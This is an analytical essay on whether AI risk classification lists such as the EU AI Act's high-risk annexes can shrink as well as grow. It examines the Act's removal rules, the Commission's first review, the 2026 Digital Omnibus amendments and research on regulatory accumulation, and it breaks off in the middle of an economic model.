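# Should AI risk classification lists be built to shrink as well as grow?

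## What is a high-risk AI list, and what does being on one mean?

A high-risk AI list is a legal list of AI uses or products that carry extra duties because lawmakers judge them likely to cause serious harm. Each use case, product group or category on the list is an entry. Software that filters job applications falls under an entry on the European Union's list, so the firm selling it must test and document it and make sure that people can supervise it. The maker of a spam filter has none of these duties because no entry covers spam filters. Legislators favour lists because AI has too many applications to regulate them all with equal care, and because firms can check in advance whether the extra duties apply to them.

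A high-risk list records a judgement of risk made at one date, while the technology, its uses and the surrounding law keep changing. This is the main reason to ask whether lawmakers should build the list to shrink as well as grow. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, amend its list because of such changes. The Act's criteria for judging risk include how widely people use a system, whether it has already done harm, whether a human can override it, and how far other EU law already prevents the harm or offers redress. Any of these facts can change within a few years, in either direction. A tool that made many mistakes when lawmakers listed it may later make fewer than the clerk it assists. A tool on trial in three schools may spread to every school in a country. A new law for one industry may control a hazard so well that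 the old entry only duplicates it.

### The European model

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk: a few banned practices at the top, then high risk, then limited risk, then the large majority of systems, which pose little or no risk. The high-risk level depends on two annexes to the Act, which work quite differently.

Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, an online copy of the text, has 25 use cases across these areas. The education entries cover software that decides admissions, marks students' work, assesses what level of schooling a person should receive, or monitors exams for cheating. The essential services entries cover systems that decide on welfare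 benefits, score people's credit, price life and health insurance, or rank emergency calls. Several entries have exclusions. The credit entry excludes fraud detection, and the remote biometric identification entry excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

Some entries are much broader than others. One covers emotion recognition for almost any purpose, apart from the workplace and school uses that the Act bans. Another covers only lie detectors and similar tools used by the police. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how many systems the duties apply to, and a list could lose several narrow entries while the number of regulated systems kept growing.

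Annex I lists product laws instead of uses. The 20 laws in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* cover products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices, cars and drones. An AI system becomes high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions. It must be a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before it goes on sale. The second condition depends on a judgement that other legislators made for other reasons, so risk categories don't always match. EU medical device law requires outside assessment for medium-risk devices as well as high-risk ones, so a medium-risk device can contain an AI system that is high-risk under the AI Act. EU legislators acknowledged this in the Act's preamble. "High-risk" is a legal status that applies when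 defined conditions are met, whether or not anyone has measured the danger of the particular system.

Annex I has two sections, which determine how the AI Act's duties apply to a product. For products under the 11 laws in Section A, the duties apply directly, alongside those of the product law. For products under the nine laws in Section B, which include those on cars, aviation and now machinery, the duties apply to manufacturers only once regulators have written them into each industry's own rules.

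### The duties, and when they begin

Most of the burden falls on the provider, the firm that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Under the European Union's Act, a provider must run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in service, test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and examine its training data for errors and bias. It must write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, build in automatic logging, supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, and design the system so that a person can override or stop it. It must also have a quality management system, draw up a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. The provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most of Annex III, and only the biometric entries can require an outside body.

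Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have duties too. They must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it performs, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it appears dangerous. Employers must tell workers before they use such a system on them. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring or life and health insurance systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Some entries bring heavier duties. For example, two competent people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it.

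These duties are not yet in force. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, they begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Legislators postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026 largely because the technical standards that firms would use to show compliance were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by the time of that update. The duties will not apply to systems already on the market before the start dates unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

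Annex III entries are not yet in operation, so when people argue about shortening the list, their estimates of what an entry costs or how much harm it prevents are forecasts.

### The exemption for a single system

A system can match an Annex III entry word for word and still escape the duties. Article 6(3) of the European Union's Act exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

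- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicates among a large number of applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the tone of a finished document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human judgement. A program that checks whether a teacher has strayed from her usual grading is the drafters' own example.
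- It prepares the ground for an assessment, by indexing files or translating documents.

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. A recruitment tool that scores candidates on their predicted performance therefore stays high-risk, even if it plays only a small part in the hiring decision.

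The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system in the EU database, and hand over the reasoning if an authority asks. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty, but that legislators kept a simplified version after the EU's data protection authorities objected. According to the firm, draft Commission guidelines treat the exemption as narrow. An AI agent that combines several steps must qualify as a whole, even if each step would qualify alone.

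Article 6(3) exempts individual systems, while delisting takes an entry off the list and so ends its extra duties for everyone in the category. The exemption depends on what one system contributes to a decision, and the entry still applies to every competitor whose product does more. If the Commission removed the entry on exam monitoring, even the most intrusive product in that market would be free of those duties, whether or not it profiled people. The provider of an exempted system must still register it publicly and write an assessment that an inspector can dispute, but after a delisting no provider in the category would have to file anything under the entry. The exemption can therefore deal with a harmless system caught by a sound entry, but not with an entry whose central cases have become safe, because those systems do influence decisions and many of them profile people.

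### Two other designs

The United States sorts medical devices, including those that run on AI, into three classes. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only meet general rules, such as those on labelling and registration. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs and much diagnostic software, and adds special controls for each type. Makers of class III devices, such as implantable pacemakers, must generally prove safety and effectiveness to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. Most class II devices go through a lighter check called premarket notification, or "510(k)", in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. The FDA can relax its control of a device type by moving it down a class, or by keeping it in the same class and waiving the notification. The agency refused a petition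 for such a waiver for radiology AI.

A compute threshold does not rely on categories of use. The EU regulates general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and can serve many purposes, by capability rather than use. The Act presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that a computer performs. Its developer must then evaluate the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. As training runs get bigger, more models cross the threshold each year without any official deciding to add them. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, since a developer who reaches the same capability with less computation may stay below the threshold. Because the threshold is a proxy, its relation to risk changes over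 time even if the number stays the same.

### How a list can shrink

Delisting is the most direct way to shorten a list, and there are at least five others. The table's examples for delisting, a changed threshold and expiry are hypothetical.

| Way of shrinking | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delisting | An entry leaves the list, and its extra duties end for the whole category | The Commission strikes out AI that watches for cheating in exams |
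| Narrowing | The entry stays, but a new definition or exemption reduces the number of systems it covers | In 2026 the EU tightened its definition of a "safety component" |
| Down-classification | A category moves to a less strict tier and remains regulated | The FDA moves a device type from class III to class II |
| Transfer to another law | A different statute takes over the duties | In 2026 the EU moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I |
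| Changed threshold | A number rises, and the cases beneath it drop out | The Commission raises the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations |
| Expiry | An entry lapses on a set date unless lawmakers renew it (a sunset clause) | An entry adopted in 2027 ends in 2032 for want of a renewal |

These routes preserve very different amounts of protection. The machinery transfer shortened Section A, but the European Union also required the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028, so the intended level of safety is the same. The effect of narrowing a definition can be slight or drastic, depending on the wording. Under the tightened definition, AI used in a product solely for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. How much that exception limits the narrowing will depend on how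 authorities interpret it.

Delisting and expiry can both take an entry off the list and free its category from the high-risk rules, but only expiry does so if no one acts, because the entry lapses unless someone renews it. The European Union has set a time limit on the Commission's power to amend Annex III, but not on the entries themselves. That power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

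### Two kinds of error, and a ratchet

A list is over-inclusive when it covers systems whose risk does not justify the duties, and under-inclusive when it leaves out systems whose risk would justify them. In 2026, the European Union's legislators found both problems in the AI Act. They wrote that the old definition of a safety component risked extending high-risk status further than the Act's logic could justify. They also found that the Act did not explicitly ban AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, a use that had spread widely since they adopted the Act, so they added a ban.

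Removing an entry corrects over-inclusion if the systems it covers no longer pose the risk for which lawmakers listed them. If they still do, the removal is premature and creates under-inclusion. The entry can be put back, which is called relisting, but that takes time, and in the meantime the systems are on sale without the duties that listing imposes.

If lists gather over-inclusive entries and rarely lose them, a likely cause is a one-way ratchet, a set of rules or incentives that makes additions easy and removals rare. Because the term describes a mechanism, the length of a list is weak evidence for it. Few removals alone are also weak evidence, because a list made up entirely of dangerous uses should lose very few entries. Showing that a ratchet exists requires more specific evidence, such as entries that stay on after their risk has fallen, or a procedure that makes entries harder to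 remove than to add.

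## Can entries leave today's AI lists, and have any left?

Entries can leave the European Union's list of high-risk AI uses, but so far none has. The list, Annex III, still contains the 25 use cases that legislators wrote into it in 2024. The Commission can remove entries, but it must meet a harder test than it would to add them, and it probably cannot use this power before December 2027. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, shrank a different part of the high-risk category, AI in regulated products, by passing a new law.

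### Two tests in Article 7

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* sets out when the Commission can change Annex III by delegated act, a measure that amends part of a law without the full legislative process. To add a use case, the Commission must show that the systems belong to one of the eight existing areas and that their risk is equal to or greater than the risk from systems already on the list. To remove one, it must show that the systems no longer pose any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that the deletion would not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law.

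The test for adding a system therefore compares its risk with that of systems already on the list, while the test for removing one considers only whether its own risk is still significant. As a result, the Commission can neither add nor remove a kind of system whose risk is significant but slightly lower than that of everything else on the list, and whether it is listed depends on what legislators decided in 2024.

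Some gap between the thresholds for adding and removing a use case is useful, because firms need a long time to set up testing and documentation, and a use case that moved on and off the list with every new study would be a nuisance. But Article 7 doesn't limit the size of the gap. A use case could lose nine-tenths of its original risk and stay on the list if the remaining tenth still counted as significant.

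Additions face one obstacle that removals don't, because the Commission can delete an entry from any area but can add use cases only within the existing eight. A new area needs legislation. When a member state suggested listing therapy chatbots that fall outside medical device law, the Commission replied that most of them would not fit any current use case.

The Commission must weigh the same eleven criteria in both cases. Besides those mentioned earlier, they include whether people can opt out of the system's decision, how much power the deployer has over them, how sensitive the data is, and what benefits the system brings. Benefits and protection from other laws can both count in favour of removal. Two of the criteria tend to count against it. One lets the Commission consider "significant concerns" about harm as well as harm itself, and documented allegations are enough to show such concerns.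 The other forbids it to treat damage to health, safety or rights as easily reversible, even if a technical remedy exists.

### What the tests imply

A weak entry on the list can make it easier to add others. Under Article 7, the Commission compares a candidate with the systems already on the list, but the article doesn't specify which of them. Suppose four entries had risk scores of 9, 8, 7 and 3 on some common scale, and the Commission was considering a candidate with a score of 4. The candidate would fall short of the average, 6.75, but it would pass if the Commission compared it with the weakest entry. The list would then have two weak entries with which to compare the next candidate. Removing the entry that scored 3 first would relieve the firms it covered and also raise the minimum to 7, which would keep the candidate off the list.

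So far, no weak entry on the list has been used to justify adding another. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first annual review of the list, compares several proposed additions with existing entries and rejects them. The Commission turned down cameras that detect traffic offences or measure crowd density because they mostly concern administrative offences or public safety and so pose less risk than the law enforcement entries. It also turned down certain systems for livestock farming. It compared the cameras with entries in the same area, which limits the influence of a weak entry elsewhere on the list. Still, the wording of Article 7 would permit a comparison with that weaker entry, and the Commission considers that it has some discretion in applying the criteria.

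The requirement that overall protection must not fall is harder to interpret. The high-risk duties presumably protect somebody a little, so ending them reduces protection unless another law supplies it. On a strict reading, the Commission could remove an entry only if another EU law already controlled the risk or if the duties had no effect. On a loose reading, the requirement adds nothing, because systems that pose no significant risk do not need significant protection.

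Some systems may be safe because listing forces their providers to test and document them. Their measured risk would be low, so they would meet the risk condition, but deleting the entry would remove the cause of their safety. On a sensible middle reading, the protection requirement blocks removal in that case, and it should. An entry will then be hard to remove unless its risk has fallen for some other reason or another law has taken over.

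Entries that duplicate other EU law are therefore the most promising candidates for removal. In its review, the Commission repeatedly cited such overlaps as reasons not to extend the Act. It set aside a proposed ban on AI for developing malware because various EU laws seemed to cover the risk. It cited medical device law, the Digital Services Act and data protection law when it decided not to list therapy chatbots and AI companions for now. The published review does not analyse whether other law makes any existing entry redundant. The Commission does plan to study how the AI Act fits with other EU law once enforcement has begun, but its aim is to learn "whether further regulatory intervention is necessary".

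The risk condition may also be stricter than the Commission's description of it. The Commission's review says it requires showing that a use case "no longer poses a high risk of harm", but Article 7 requires that the systems no longer pose "any significant risks". A use case whose risk had fallen from high to moderate would meet the Commission's version but could well fail the statute's. The statute prevails, so a removal based on the looser version would be open to legal challenge.

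Article 7 applies the same test to "modifying" a use case as to adding one. That makes sense when the change widens an entry, but when the change narrows one, the text leaves unclear whether the Commission must assess the systems that stay or those that drop out. If it must assess only the systems that stay, it could take most of an entry off the list without showing that the excluded systems were safe. If the excluded systems must satisfy the removal test, narrowing an entry is as difficult as delisting it.

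The Commission can also reduce the list's effect by changing the exemption for individual systems. Under Article 6 of the Act, it may loosen the exemption by adding or modifying conditions when it has concrete and reliable evidence that some systems under Annex III pose no significant risk. It must tighten the exemption by deleting a condition when such evidence shows that protection requires this.

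The Commission may not be able to use any of these powers yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 7 takes effect for Annex III on 2 December 2027, when the duties begin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is hard to reconcile with that date because it confers the power for five years from 1 August 2024. If the later date applies, the Commission cannot add or remove entries until then, when only about twenty months of its first five-year term will be left. It must report on the power nine months before that term ends, by about November 2028, when it will have had less than a year to use it.

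### Who can object, and what the reviews look for

Under Article 97, a delegated act that changes Annex III enters into force only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, and the act can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time, but acts already in force remain valid. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so the Commission's change takes effect unless one of them reaches that threshold in time.

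These rules are the same for additions and removals, so any imbalance must come from the tests in Article 7 or from whatever leads the Commission to propose a change.

Article 112 governs that earlier stage, and most of its wording about the list concerns growth. In the European Commission's online copy, *Article 112*, the annual review covers "the need for amendment" of Annex III, which leaves room for removals. A wider review, due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, covers amendments "extending existing area headings or adding new area headings", with no mention of deleting or merging them. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, must also develop a methodology for evaluating risk levels and for "the inclusion of new systems" in the list, but the article never mentions removal.

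The terms of a review influence what officials collect. An office legally required to design a method for including systems will tend to consult, search and classify with inclusion in mind. It could comply fully with Article 112 without ever developing a method for finding unnecessary entries. Still, one could read too much into the wording, because Article 7 explicitly grants the power to remove entries, and "amendment" in Article 112 may have been meant to cover both additions and removals.

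### The first annual review

The Commission adopted its first review on 20 May 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission had missed an August 2025 deadline. The review drew on member states' views, a public consultation and reports of AI incidents.

Many member states told the Commission in meetings that they saw no need to amend Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally thought amendments premature, because the duties did not yet apply and the Commission had not issued its guidelines on which systems the entries cover. The specific concerns they raised were all reasons to lengthen the list. Besides therapy chatbots, these involved software for personalised learning and systems that public authorities might use to grant driving licences, gun licences or permits to work with explosives.

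The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses. Around 20% of respondents proposed new use cases or wider versions of existing ones, or questioned whether the list needed new areas. The European Commission reported that a majority did not support removing any current use case.

This is weaker evidence against removal than it sounds. When the Commission judged how many respondents found the list adequate, it included everyone who had not commented on the question, and it did not publish how many people that was. It also did not publish how many respondents asked for removals, which entries they named or what reasons they gave. If a majority "did not support" removals, the share who wanted them could still be 5% or 45%. That share matters because companies and associations sent 243 of the 547 responses, and the firms that expect to bear the duties are the most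 likely to ask for a shorter list.

Counting silence as satisfaction favours the existing list, so it works against additions as well as removals. But the Commission treated people who wanted additions differently from those who wanted removals. It gave the approximate share who wanted a longer list, described their proposals and assessed them against the criteria in Article 7. These proposals included software that screens tenants or decides who can get a phone or utility contract, pricing systems for motor and home insurance, debt collection tools, and infrastructure systems that are not safety components. The review contains no comparable account of what advocates of a shorter list proposed.

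The incident data came mainly from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws mostly on news coverage and recorded 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. The Commission set aside almost half because they fell outside the AI Act or because other EU laws, such as those on data protection and copyright, dealt with them. About 10% concerned Annex I products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission also set aside hypothetical incidents and those that the Act's transparency rules were likely to address, such as unlabelled deepfakes.

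That left around 30% of the incidents for closer analysis. About two-thirds of these concerned practices that the Act bans or might ban. The remaining third, roughly 380 incidents, concerned the areas in Annex III.

The Commission then checked whether an existing entry covered each of these incidents. A substantial portion matched an entry. These included police use of facial recognition, CV screening, and an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefit for fraud and led to unnecessary investigations. A considerable number belonged to a listed area but did not clearly match any entry in it. Many of these were political disinformation campaigns that used deepfakes, and the Commission marked them for further monitoring. This is a reasonable way to look for gaps, because a harmful incident that no entry covers may point to an omission, and a cluster of them is a good reason to investigate.

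Starting with a harm and checking whether the list covers it is a poor way to find unnecessary entries, because an entry that matches no incident never comes up. To find such entries, the Commission would have to go through the 25 use cases one at a time and check how many organisations use such systems, how often they go wrong and what other law applies. A count of incidents for each entry would have helped, but the Commission gave only rough proportions because the database's summaries were too short for precise classification. A count of zero would not prove an entry unnecessary, since it could mean that the systems are safe, that hardly anyone uses them or that journalists rarely write about them.

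The Commission treated the absence of incidents as evidence when deciding whether to add an entry. It decided against listing software for people who teach themselves partly because it had found no incidents involving such software. It did not apply that reasoning to entries already on the list. One defence is that whoever wants a change should have to prove the case for it, a rule that also protects firms from hasty additions. But that burden of proof is fair only if somebody has the job of trying to meet it. No part of the review had the specific task of finding candidates for removal, whereas campaigners, member states and the incident search all produced candidates for addition.

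The Commission set out the test for removing entries from Annex III and named removal as a possible outcome of the incident analysis, but it left the list the same length. Because no high-risk duties were in force, it had no compliance costs to measure, no inspection results, and no way to compare a use case before and after the duties began. Deleting an entry on this evidence would have been a guess. The lack of removals in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence that the list can grow but not shrink.

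The plans for later reviews are more worrying. Every item the Commission flagged for monitoring would extend the list or the bans if it led to any change. The Commission also asked national authorities to pay particular attention to systems that belong to a listed area but match no listed use case, once enforcement begins. It did promise to follow changes in technology and use more generally, which could reveal falling risks. But after a few years of enforcement, it will probably have much more information about possible additions than about possible removals.

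The second review was due in 2026 but had not appeared by early December. If the Commission finishes it before the duties start in December 2027, the review will have the same limitation as the first.

### How legislators shrank the scope

The annual review covers Annex III and the banned practices but not Annex I, the list of product laws, which is where legislators made their cuts. The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its 43 amendments to the AI Act do not change Annex III, Article 7 or Article 112, but several reduce what high-risk status means for products.

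Moving machinery to Section B was the most visible change. Only the AI Act's classification rule, rules on real-world testing and final provisions now apply to AI in machinery, with some rules on supervised trials to follow later. The European Union ordered requirements for machinery law that must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

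Parliament proposed deleting Section A and moving its contents to Section B, according to an April 2026 Council negotiating paper published by Table.Briefings (2026). Legislators eventually moved only one of the twelve laws.

The tighter definition of a "safety component" has a wider effect because it applies across every product law in Annex I. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The preamble leaves it to the provider to determine that purpose, so classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the product. The main limit on the provider's discretion is the exception for components whose failure would endanger people. Legislators also excluded products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.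 This should take the AI in some wireless devices out of the high-risk category.

For the laws that remain in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the AI Act's duties it can limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection. It must do so without reducing the overall level of protection, a condition very close to the one for removing an Annex III entry. Unlike Article 7, which allows the Commission to remove entries but sets no date, this provision requires it to act by a deadline, so legislators can evidently set a timetable for relaxing duties.

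The same regulation lengthened the list of banned practices by prohibiting AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission's incident analysis had identified this gap in the earlier list, and according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had told the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky by March 2026 that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. In this case, evidence of harm and political pressure produced a new rule within months.

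The cuts were not based on evidence that risk had fallen. Legislators justified the machinery transfer by citing overlapping laws and the need for simpler rules, and did not find that AI in machinery had become safer. They didn't need to, because Article 7's removal test binds only the Commission. The Commission must therefore meet a demanding test and produce evidence on risk to remove an entry from the list, while legislators need only a political majority. So far, only legislation has reduced the scope of the high-risk rules.

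### A gap in protection, or a cosmetic change?

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue against the machinery transfer on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record to establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The AI Act has rules on data, bias, cybersecurity and quality management, and in their view machinery law has no AI-specific equivalent. Until the Commission supplies such rules, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards, but standards only explain how to meet legal requirements and cannot replace them. They add that the Act already had ways of avoiding duplication, and they attribute the transfer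 to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

According to the regulation's preamble, the new machinery requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 to avoid a legal gap. The high-risk duties for other Annex I products begin on the same day. Workers have not lost an existing protection, because the AI Act's duties had never applied to machinery. Under the original timetable, those duties would have protected workers from August 2027, but the general postponement delayed this by a year and would have done so even without the transfer.

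The unions' worry about reliability is harder to answer. Before the transfer, the duties would have begun automatically on a fixed date. Now they depend on the Commission completing a further measure in time, and the regulation has no fallback if it doesn't. The Commission was about nine months late with its first review of the list, and the standards bodies missed both of their deadlines, so this measure could well be late too. If it were, the AI in a lift would have to meet the high-risk requirements from August 2028 but the AI brake on a forklift would not, although machinery law's general safety rules would still apply to the brake.

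In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, several European organisations object more broadly that legislators reopened the Act before some of its most important safeguards had started to apply. Member states had made much the same argument for leaving Annex III unchanged. It is a strong argument against deleting an entry as low-risk, because nobody yet has the evidence to show that it is. It is weaker against the machinery transfer, because lawyers can see from the texts that two laws overlap before either has been enforced.

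The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo has nearly the opposite complaint. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks that the Act overregulates, that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the Omnibus mostly postpones its problems. The unfinished standards have to work for sectors as different as healthcare and policing. Too few assessment bodies are qualified to check a product under several laws at once. A firm unsure which procedure applies to it may be just as unsure seventeen months later. She does praise the ban on intimate images as a specific fix for a demonstrable problem.

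Her verdict concerns the Omnibus as a whole, and she does not discuss the machinery transfer. She is clearly right about Annex III, since every entry survived and only the starting date moved. It is too early to tell for products, because the effect will depend on how the Commission uses its power to limit duplicate duties, due by August 2027, and on what it writes into machinery law a year later. If those machinery rules closely follow the AI Act's requirements, the transfer would seem to have changed little, but much weaker rules would prove the unions right.

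### Other AI lists

Under Article 52(5) of the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, if it offers objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company can ask again six months later. The Digital Omnibus did not change this rule. Article 7 gives the maker of an exam-monitoring program no comparable right. The rules differ because a designation concerns one model, whose developer can supply the evidence, while an Annex III entry covers a whole market. But without such a right, no outsider can require the Commission to consider whether an entry still belongs on the list.

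In the United States, a list of this kind governs the federal government's own use of AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget created it in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10, which listed "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" uses separately. In April 2025, under a new administration, the office replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, which has a single category of "high-impact" AI and a shorter list of uses that agencies must presume are in it. The office therefore removed entries about a year after writing them. It did not have to show that their risk had fallen, and the new memorandum does not explain the changes entry by entry. This was quick and easy, but it left no public record of whether the removed entries had been unnecessary or had merely lost political support.

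South Korea's list is part of a statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act defines "high-impact AI" by areas of use such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, hiring and loan decisions. A company can ask the responsible ministry to confirm whether its system qualifies. The government can add areas by presidential decree, but the act as passed does not let it remove an area that the statute names, so removing one requires the National Assembly to amend the law.

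## Do rules and risk lists grow more easily than they shrink?

AI risk lists are too new to show a long-run pattern, so evidence on whether they can shrink has to come from older rules. Researchers study this mainly as regulatory accumulation, which happens when governments add rules faster than they remove them. They have found it in almost every democracy and policy field they have examined. Accumulation alone doesn't show that rules are hard to remove, because a government that repealed rules freely would still accumulate them if it faced enough new problems.

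### Three ways to count rules

By the simplest measure, length, US federal rules have grown far more than they have shrunk. Dawson and Seater (2008), in *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth*, counted the pages of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains every federal regulation in force, and found that it grew from 19,335 pages in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. The average increase was 3.5% a year, and the few declines were small. The Code reflects the stock of rules, while the Federal Register, which commentators often cite instead, reflects the flow of new ones (Council of Economic Advisers, *The Growth Potential of Deregulation*). Even deregulation adds pages to the Register, because an agency that repeals a rule must publish the repeal there.

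Page counts can miss real deregulation. Between 1978 and 1998, an OECD index of regulation in seven industries, including airlines, railways and road freight, fell by 66%. Dawson and Seater report that over the same years, the parts of the Code on highways, shipping and transportation shrank by less than 2%, from 8,400 pages to 8,261. The two measures don't cover quite the same industries, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Page counts also don't measure how strictly agencies enforce the rules.

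A second measure counts words that command or forbid, such as "shall" and "must". Using a database called RegData, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, found more than a million such restrictions in federal regulations, nearly 20% more than in 1997. Padding doesn't raise this count, but a duty to print a label counts as much as a duty to run a clinical trial. The measure can also count an exemption as a restriction, because one that begins "this section shall not apply to" contains a "shall". The exclusion for fraud detection in the EU's credit-scoring entry likewise lengthens the text while reducing what it covers.

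Political scientists who compare countries use a third measure, the policy portfolio. Limberg, Knill and Steinebach (2022), in *Condemned to complexity?*, describe it as a grid. Each column is a target, meaning something a government might address, such as sulphur dioxide from factories. Each row is a type of instrument, such as a ban, a tax or a subsidy. For environmental policy they used 48 targets and 12 instruments, which makes 576 possible combinations. The size of a country's portfolio is the share of those combinations that it has in place. Differences in drafting style between countries don't affect this measure. But it leaves out regional and local law, and a country's portfolio size stays the same if it halves a pollution limit.

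### Growth across countries

*Testing theories of policy growth* (2024) applied the grid to environmental policy in 21 OECD countries. The average country had 40 combinations in place in 1976 and 115 in 2020, when Japan had the fewest (46) and France the most (230). According to *When policies pile up* (Goltings, 2026), a project by the political scientist Christoph Knill collected such data for 25 countries and found that both social and environmental policies had accumulated in every one. Accumulation was fastest where the bodies that write policies were most separate from those that carry them out. Party ideology seems to matter little, since Fernández‐I‐Marín, Knill and Steinebach found that governments of the left and the right added to social policy at similar rates.

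Even liberalisation can add rules. Adam, Hurka and colleagues, in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* (2019), observe that countries that decriminalised abortion replaced a plain prohibition with detailed conditions and procedures, and that legal prostitution came to be regulated much like other service industries. They see accumulation as largely a product of social progress and think large-scale deregulation would be a mistake. They credit the accumulated policies with better public health, cleaner rivers and stronger individual rights. But they worry that administrations may be unable to carry out everything legislators adopt.

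These studies are better evidence about additions than about removals. The statistical model in *Testing theories of policy growth* predicts when a country will add a combination, but it assumes, based on earlier research, that old policies are difficult to end. Testing whether removal is difficult requires a list from which governments have tried to remove items.

### Occupational licensing, a list that rarely shrinks

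Each American state requires licences for some occupations, and its legislature can end a requirement by repealing the licensing law. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, searched legislative audits, regulators' reports and other records for such repeals. They found eight in 40 years, at a time when licensing directly affected nearly 30% of American workers.

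Courts forced two of the eight removals, and several of the others involved tiny occupations. Virginia had four licensed naturopaths when it stopped licensing them in 1972, and Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers when it repealed their licensing law in 1983. Colorado's egg candlers, who inspect eggs by holding them up to a light, were declining in number. People later tried to restore four of the eight licences. Alabama, for example, stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and began again in 2013.

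Several states kept licences that their official reviewers had recommended ending, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean that nearly every licence was worth keeping. Hawaii's auditor recommended at least three times that the state deregulate barbers and beauty workers, and the legislature voted each time to keep the licences. Reviewers in Maryland recommended in 1982, 1992 and 2012 that the state stop licensing foresters, and the legislature didn't act. Thornton and Timmons also describe nine attempts, up to 2014, to end licensing for whole groups of occupations at once, none of which had succeeded. Licences that survive after a state's own reviewers find them unnecessary are better evidence of a one-way ratchet than the length of any list.

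The count is now more than ten years old. In 2016, the libertarian Cato Institute still described significant state reform as rare, but in 2020 Florida passed a single law that ended licensing for several occupations, including hair braiders and interior designers. This shows that a legislature can remove requirements if it wants to enough.

Thornton and Timmons compare licensing with union representation, which workers can end by petition and vote. From 2001 to 2010, workers filed over 700 such petitions a year. About half led to a vote, and unions lost around 60% of those votes, or roughly 200 a year. We can compare the procedures but not the totals, because there are far more unionised workplaces than licensed occupations. Unionised workers can start the process themselves, whereas a hair braider who wants her occupation delicensed has to persuade a legislature or win a lawsuit. A company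 whose product falls under an entry in Annex III is in a similar position to the hair braider.

### What growth in rules may cost

Several economists have tried to estimate how much accumulated regulation slows the economy. Dawson and Seater's equation, in simplified form, is:

log Y = a + [b + f(R)] × t + c × log R + u

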